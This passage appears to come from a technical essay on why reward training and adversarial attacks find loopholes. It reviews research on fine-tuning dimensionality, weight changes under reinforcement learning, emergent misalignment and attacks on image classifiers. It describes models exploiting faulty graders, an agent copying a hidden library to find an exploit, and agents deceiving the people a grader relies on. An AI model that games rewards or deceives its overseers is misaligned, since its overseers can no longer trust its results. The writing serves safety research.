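Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to a small random set of directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random projection, and z is a list of d numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which training reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%.

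Fine-tuning the largest version of RoBERTa to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases required adjusting about 200 numbers. BERT-Base, which is smaller and less thoroughly pretrained, required about 1,600. This count, called the intrinsic dimension, also fell steadily as pretraining went on. The performance target is lenient for yes-or-no tasks, because guessing already gets many answers right, but the trend suggests that pretraining leaves fine-tuning little to specify.

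Reinforcement learning can work by adjusting even fewer numbers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, each controlling the strength of a fixed random pattern applied throughout the network. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with supervised training.

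Some of that gain may have little to do with mathematics. In another comparison, which took its baseline from earlier research, the same model scored 88.2% on these problems before fine-tuning and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. On a harder test, though, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%, and full training raised it to 78.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well.

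With so few numbers to train, a global search can replace gradient descent. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used one in *How Low Can You Go*. It tries settings across the whole permitted range and uses the results to choose the next ones. They limited the range to roughly what GRPO could have covered in the same run. With one, two or four trained numbers, the search beat GRPO by an average of 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points on the two main mathematics tests, across four base models. Gradient descent was therefore not missing a much better solution in this small space. The graders checked for correct answers, so the result can't show whether a global search would find more exploits.

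### Whether few directions mean few possible minds

Some critics of the case for AI risk use results like these to argue that training can reach only a small range of minds, whereas pessimists often picture a vast space of possible minds with humans in one corner. The critics say trained networks vary far less than their number of weights suggests, and cite a method that trains a network of about 30 million weights along 40 directions or fewer. They concede that ordinary training is less restricted, but expect its results to occupy few dimensions too. Because developers also use similar learning methods and mostly human text, the critics expect near-future AIs to resemble one another and, to some extent, people.

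This is a reasonable argument against expecting training to pick a mind at random from everything a network could compute, but it is weaker when applied to loopholes, because models can differ greatly even along a few dimensions. A single dimension could run from careful to reckless, and 40 dimensions with ten settings each have 10⁴⁰ combinations. The useful directions also depend on the objective, so if the grader is faulty, they may include the ones that exploit it.

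### How much of the network changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and related methods. These methods changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. The changes were spread across nearly all the layers and had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they were not confined to a few directions, although training in only a few directions can work.

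The small share of weights that change is partly an effect of how computers store them. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 0.5 is about 0.504, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves the stored value the same. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in a more precise format, which produced models that performed just as well but left no weights unchanged.

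Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a check designed for bfloat16 and found that between 36% and 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. They agree that rounding makes this share look larger but don't think it fully explains the result. Five runs from one starting model, with different data and methods, tended to change the same weights, so the starting model influences where reward training makes its visible changes.

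### Staying close to the original outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is biased toward solutions to a new task that stay closest to the model's original outputs. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities much better than supervised training that reached the same score on the new task.

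The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence on the new task:

KL(old, new) = sum over answers y of p_old(y) × ln[p_old(y) / p_new(y)]

In a small image experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In the language models, it explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation.

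Reinforcement learning stays close to the pretrained model because it learns from the model's own answers. Supervised training can stay close too. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels nearest to the model's original outputs in the image experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

A fine-tuned model can stay close to the original and still exploit the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when rewards are 0 or 1, training converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always earn the reward. If the network can represent any policy, this closest policy drops the failed answers and keeps the rest in their original proportions. For the earlier model that fooled the grader ten times as often as it answered correctly, the closest policy therefore fools the grader in ten out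 of every eleven answers.

The direction of the comparison also matters. The table shows the divergence when an exploit rises to 50% of answers and the other answers keep their relative proportions.

| Starting rate of the exploit | KL(old, new) | KL(new, old) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| One in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The divergences in the first column are the kind that best predicted forgetting, and they barely depend on how rare the exploit was before fine-tuning. A model could therefore forget very little and still have acquired a behavior that it almost never showed before.

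### Whether small changes keep behaviour familiar

The reassuring argument about fine-tuning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.
2. Slight changes to the weights cause only slight changes in behaviour.
3. So a fine-tuned model behaves much like the pretrained one.

A small change in a model's weights can change its behavior a lot, though people often assume otherwise without saying so. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and its total is the log-odds of some action. If each weight moves by 0.001, up or down at random, the total typically changes by about 0.06, which changes the odds by 7% or less. If every weight moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 4.1 and the odds increase sixtyfold. The weights move the same distance in both cases, and gradient descent makes coordinated changes of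 the second kind.

*PRISM* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, an earlier stage of training on selected data. The table shows how far each stage moved two models with eight billion weights each, and how many of 200 mathematics problems they solved.

| Model and stage | Relative distance | Problems solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, mid-training | 0.175 | 16.9% to 75.5% |
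| Granite-3.3, reinforcement learning | 0.0003 | 75.5% to 79.5% |
| Nemotron-H, mid-training | 0.112 | 66.6% to 61.6% |
| Nemotron-H, reinforcement learning | 0.0003 | 61.6% to 83.0% |

For Nemotron-H, one change was several hundred times smaller than the other but affected the score far more. Models that move equally far can also end up with different abilities. Two versions of Granite moved almost equally far in mid-training on different mixtures of data. After reinforcement learning, one answered 53% of a set of hard science questions correctly and the other 36%.

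A layer's weights can also change without much effect on the model's behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a coding model trained with reinforcement learning towards different goals. Their weights differed by similar amounts in nearly every layer, but swapping layers between them showed that the first and last quarters of the network had almost no influence on the difference in behaviour.

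Changing how a model's answer begins can change its behaviour a lot, even with its weights unchanged. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%, and changed the model's word choices much less after the first two positions. If all other openings are grouped together, the change in the opening's probability is a KL divergence of only 0.56.

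### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence against the second premise is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect mostly disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

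*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later experiments in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice had a similar effect, even when it could make only a single rank-one change to the model. This shows that changing the model in one direction can be enough, but not that the change was small. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the phenomenon is, used a rank-one setup from these experiments, and that setup multiplies the change by a large factor.

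Restricting fine-tuning to low-rank changes can even make its effects broader. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the insecure code. After low-rank training, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after training all the weights on the same examples. They suggest that adopting a generally bad character was a shortcut for the low-rank change, whereas full training had enough capacity to learn the specific coding habit. The pattern depends on the data, since full training on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, in roughly 24% of answers. The results cover one family of models, and some rest on a single run.

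The bad character seems to exist in the model before this training. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text twice, with instructions describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, and compared the model's internal activity. In each of four subjects, four of the 5,120 directions captured much of the difference, and these directions overlapped heavily between subjects. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

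Blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have stopped the training from working at all. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security course in the model's written answers. The model had already been trained to be helpful and safe, so either pretraining or that later stage could have created the pattern.

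*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and found large differences in susceptibility to misalignment from fine-tuning, with no clear link to model size. According to the paper, some apparent misalignment may be lost ability, since a model can give a harmful answer because it no longer knows the right one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward.

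### Bringing out an ability or building one

Emergent misalignment is a large change in behaviour, but the model's pretraining data presumably already included dictators and criminals, and fine-tuning made the model act like such characters more often. This suggests a better version of the reassuring argument, which is that small changes to a model mostly bring out what it already contains. This limits what the model's behaviour can draw on, but not how unusual or harmful that behaviour can be.

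Most of the loopholes described so far, from flattery to test tampering, would need only this kind of change. A general habit of looking for workarounds may also need little new learning. An exploit requires new learning when the model lacks a necessary skill or knowledge and can't obtain it during the attempt, such as an attack in an unfamiliar programming language or one that depends on a detail of the grader that the model never sees.

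Rewards supply such knowledge slowly. Morris and colleagues note that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. Their training on 7,500 problems, with four answers each and three passes through the data, could therefore supply at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Worked examples carry far more information. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training mixture of ten billion tokens. With an opening of "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on the mathematics test, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mixture. The opening took only two tokens, but it relied on an association that the edited training data had created.

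A model can find an exploit that looks new without having much new knowledge in its weights. For instance, the OpenAI agent that copied a hidden software library could discover the details of the weakness by inspecting its environment. A small weight change could therefore make a model more likely to find exploits no one has seen before.

### Longer reward training

Most of these measurements come from fairly short training runs, and longer runs may change the model more. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. In three of them, 46% to 55% of the weights had changed. In the other two, from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps, 62% to 64% had changed. Those two were also trained on a wider mix of tasks, so the number of steps may not be the only reason for the difference.

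In the runs that *PRISM* tracked, the share of weights that had moved by more than 1% grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960. The distance the weights had moved levelled off much earlier, after 200 to 400 steps. A long run doesn't always change a large share of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues counted 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights as unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, although their method can overstate the figure.

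Weights could move much further than they did in these runs. Adam, a common version of gradient descent, can move each weight by at most roughly the step size at every update, as Kulkarni and colleagues note. With a step size of 0.000001, a weight can change by up to about 0.001 in 1,000 steps and 0.01 in 10,000. For a weight of 0.02, these are changes of 5% and 50%. Weights move much less in real runs because successive updates partly cancel, but a persistent reward for an exploit could keep pushing them in the same direction.

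Reinforcement learning stays close only to the model it starts from, which may already differ from the pretrained model. If that starting model was fine-tuned on worked solutions that include some cheating, as in *Countdown-Code*, the nearest policy that earns full reward may cheat too.

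## Why attacks on inputs find extreme exploits more easily than training does

By the earlier estimate, reward training would need hundreds of millions of answers to make a one-in-a-million exploit common. Finding a picture that an image classifier gets badly wrong can take a single gradient step. Both procedures follow gradients, but training changes the weights, while an attack changes only the input.

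### Tiny changes to pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network misclassify it. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image and network they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after such changes.

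Changes chosen to cause errors work far better than random ones. On handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 6% of the pixel range made a small network get every digit wrong. Random noise roughly 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by

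shift = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let each change by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and let the average weight size be 0.01. The shift is then

150,528 × (1/255) × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

If the total is the log-odds of "cat", the odds rise about 365-fold. If each value had moved up or down at random, most of the changes would have cancelled, and the total would typically have shifted by only about 0.015.

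The same idea gives a one-step attack on real networks. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x_new = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

A digit classifier that normally misclassified about 1% of digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The alterations were large, at a quarter of the pixel range, but people could still read the digits.

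The linear account is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts one of the account's assumptions. The estimate still shows how large an effect tiny coordinated changes can have, even if real networks combine them in a more complicated way.

### Pictures of nothing

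Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for pictures that a network would confidently label but people would not recognise. Starting from a nearly blank image, they repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised AlexNet's confidence in a chosen label. The confidence reached 99.99%, although the resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. These "fooling images" resemble a remote loophole more closely than adversarial examples do, because they are far from anything in the training data, while adversarial examples stay close to real pictures.

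In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training already requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the same calculation gives the gradient with respect to the input, which the attack uses.

### Good averages and single failures

One explanation for the difference is that training optimizes average performance. A classifier that fails on one picture in ten million has an excellent average, so training does almost nothing to correct the failure, but an attacker searches specifically for failures and needs to find only one.

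When inputs have many dimensions, the failures may also lie close to typical inputs. For a simple artificial dataset, *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a relation between a classifier's error rate and the average distance to the nearest point it gets wrong. Even a small error rate implies that errors lie near typical points, whatever the network's design. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes one network from this work that made no errors on ten million random points, although there were still points it would misclassify.

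Training prevents such failures much better when its objective includes them. When Goodfellow and colleagues added images of digits altered by the attack to the training data, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training can also produce the attacker, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes a program trained to defeat KataGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level. The attacker won 97% of its games after training with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

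This explains why good classifiers have bizarre failures, but not why training often fails to find loopholes. A loophole scores well on the objective, so a faulty grader rewards it in training as well as in an attack. FAR.AI accordingly rates the incentive to exploit a learned reward model as high in reinforcement learning and low when a model only imitates examples.

A better explanation of the missed loopholes is that an attack has to work on only one input, while the weights have to work on all of them. Suppose a change to the weights raises the score on one problem by 1 point but lowers it by 0.01 points on each of 999 others. The average score falls by about 0.009, so training moves away from the change, although an attacker interested only in the first problem would accept it. Large networks can treat many inputs separately, as the experiments with random labels showed, but they have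 to learn each exception. This obstacle doesn't apply to an exploit that works on every input, such as a stock phrase that a grader accepts as the answer to any problem.

### What a gradient through the grader adds

An attacker usually has another advantage, which is being able to differentiate through the grader. Suppose a network with weights θ produces a picture x, and a second network gives it the score r(x). The chain rule gives

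gradient of r with respect to θ = (∂r/∂x) × (∂x/∂θ)

The factor ∂r/∂x contains the effect of every pixel value on the score, so a single picture is enough to work out how to improve all 150,528 values at once, even if the network has never produced anything like the improved picture. Ordinary reward training gets only one score per picture and has to compare outputs that the model happened to sample. Measuring the effect of each pixel value separately this way would take more than 150,000 extra gradings.

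Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also tried to fool networks without using gradients. Their program altered pictures at random and kept an alteration if it raised a network's confidence in any label.

| Target labels | What the search changed | Information used | Confidence reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Single pixels | Scores | 99.99% (median, 200 rounds) |
| Photographs | Single pixels | Scores | 21.59% (median, 20,000 rounds) |
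| Photographs | Regular patterns | Scores | 88.11% (median, 5,000 rounds) |
| Photographs | Single pixels | Gradient | 99.99% |

For photographs, the pixel-by-pixel search worked much better with the gradient. But scores alone were nearly enough when the program varied symmetrical and repeating patterns instead of single pixels. A search without gradients can evidently find extreme exploits if its random variations happen to suit the grader's weaknesses. A pretrained language model may have a similar advantage, since its samples are already plausible text or code.

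Differentiating through the grader doesn't reveal distant solutions either. In the one-weight network, gradient descent had the exact slope at every step and still stopped short of the hump. A grader that only passes or fails an answer gives no slope in most places. Attacks on pictures work so well because a classifier's confidence changes smoothly as the pixels change. Language models can also be attacked, but gradients are harder to use on text because it consists of separate words.

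### Why the number of dimensions is not enough

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, describes the large number of input dimensions as a potential cause of adversarial examples in linear classifiers. The number of dimensions alone can't explain why attacks find exploits more easily than training does. Training adjusts a network's weights, which usually far outnumber a picture's pixels, so it would find bizarre solutions more easily than attacks do if only dimensions mattered. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, has about 800 million weights in its main network, more than 5,000 times the number of values in the photograph above.

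Small coordinated changes to many weights also add up to a large effect, as in the earlier example of a single neuron. The objective and the information in the gradient determine what that effect is.

### Image generators trained through a reward model

Experiments with some image generators can separate these explanations. Training these generators changes weights that have to work for every request, as ordinary training does, but it also differentiates through the grader, as an attack does. The generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps (50 in these experiments) to produce a picture. The grader is another network, often one that predicts how much people will like the picture.

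In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used this method, which they call DRaFT, to train Stable Diffusion to score higher on a network that rates pictures for beauty, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. A version of DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning that used only the scores. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the model kept producing nearly the same high-scoring picture.

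Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. When they sent the gradient back through all the denoising steps, the generator collapsed within just two training epochs, making the same picture for every request. This happened even though they trained only about 800,000 added weights rather than the 800 million original ones, so restricting the dimensions did not prevent the collapse. Sending the gradient back through a random number of steps helped, and *Text2Stereo* (2025), which trains a generator to make pairs of pictures for 3D viewing, does the same.

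Unstable gradients may have contributed to this collapse. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew out of control when they passed through many denoising steps. Training through all 50 steps raised the generator's average human-preference score from 0.270 to 0.303, but training through only the last step raised it to 0.347.

A generator can collapse onto one picture without having fooled the grader. If one picture deserves a score of 9.1 and all the others deserve 9.0, always producing the first gives the best average. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that this loss of variety follows from maximising the expected reward without any restriction, and disputes the view of Clark and colleagues that it points to deficiencies in the reward. Both views can be partly right. The objective does have a fault, because the beauty score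 takes no account of the request and a generator that ignores the request therefore loses no reward.

In two other experiments by Clark and colleagues, the generator raised its score in unwanted ways. When they rewarded pictures that were hard to compress, too much training filled the pictures with harsh texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms. When they rewarded pictures of mice, dogs and bears that a classifier mistook for cats, the animals kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. This training built an attack on the classifier into the generator's weights, but the pictures were much less strange than fooling images, perhaps because the generator started from realistic pictures and its weights had to work across many samples.

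Training on reward scores alone, without the reward's gradient, can lead to similar over-optimisation. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared generators after they had reached similar rewards. AlignProp, which uses the gradient, and a reinforcement learning method that used only scores both produced repetitive styles, backgrounds and lighting. This is weak evidence, because the comparison relies on looking at example pictures and was made to promote a different method. But it suggests that the gradient affects how soon a generator over-optimises more than it affects what over-optimisation looks like.

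Prabhudesai and colleagues relate the collapse they observed to a 2022 study of learned reward models by Gao and colleagues. Language models trained only on scores can also over-optimise, as apparently happened when Plesner and colleagues used a small language model as the grader. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, similarly describes differentiating through a reward model as faster for image generators but risky when that model is imperfect.

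Clark and colleagues tried to stop the pictures from becoming alike by randomly switching off as much as 95% of the beauty network's signals during training, but this failed. Rewarding the generator for variety made the pictures overly stylised. To limit over-optimisation of the preference score, they tried stopping early, penalising departures from the original model, and scaling down the weight change after training. Scaling down the change, which moves the generator part of the way back to where it started, worked best.

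### Agents that search for plans

A trained agent could also attack a grader itself, by searching for plans that the grader will rate highly. Turner doubts that developers will find an objective without exploitable flaws. If they can't, it seems unwise to build an agent whose goal is a high rating.

Suppose developers who want diamonds build an agent that looks for the plan that a grader predicts will yield the most. The grader will overrate some plans by mistake, and the more plans the agent compares, the more such a mistake is likely to have inflated the top rating. If every plan is worth 0 and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best-rated of three plans scores 0.85 on average, and the best-rated of a million scores about 4.9. This is called the optimizer's curse. A capable agent would make it worse by designing plans around the grader's mistakes,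 for example by deceiving the people whose opinions the grader relies on.

The proposed alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves and uses ratings only to choose among a few sensible plans. Someone who wants only a high reading on a step counter might attach it to a dog, but wanting to be fit gives no reason to fake the reading.

This argument is about what a finished agent pursues, and it doesn't rule out using an imperfect grader in training. Reward training reinforces the higher-rated outputs among those a model has sampled and never compares every possible plan. The argument leaves open how to ensure that training produces an agent that values diamonds rather than ratings. Such an agent must also predict which plans will produce diamonds, and a very wide search would favour plans that its predictions overrate. Supporters reply that the agent would have good reason to avoid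 searching that widely.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* also warns against using a grader that is right about ordinary inputs to guide an enormous search, but it is more hopeful about making graders reliable. It describes training that replaces the ordinary loss on each example x with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: average of [largest L(θ, x + δ) for any change δ of size at most ε]

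An attacker could fool a digit classifier trained in this way only by making changes that people could recognise, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7. The essay also describes an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues with photographs of animals. Changes that fooled specially trained classifiers also altered what people reported seeing in a brief glimpse, while random changes of the same size did not. People therefore share some of the classifiers' remaining mistakes, which is encouraging about the classifiers but also suggests that attackers can exploit human judges.

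Progress on defences has been slow. Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples and describes several years of little improvement on a standard test. FAR.AI's 2023 review cites a leading defence that classified 74% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 43% under attack. Training against attacks also relies on the fact that a very small change to a picture rarely alters what it shows, so the correct label stays the same. Changing one step of a good plan, however, can make it disastrous, and people may not be able to tell which of an advanced agent's plans are good.
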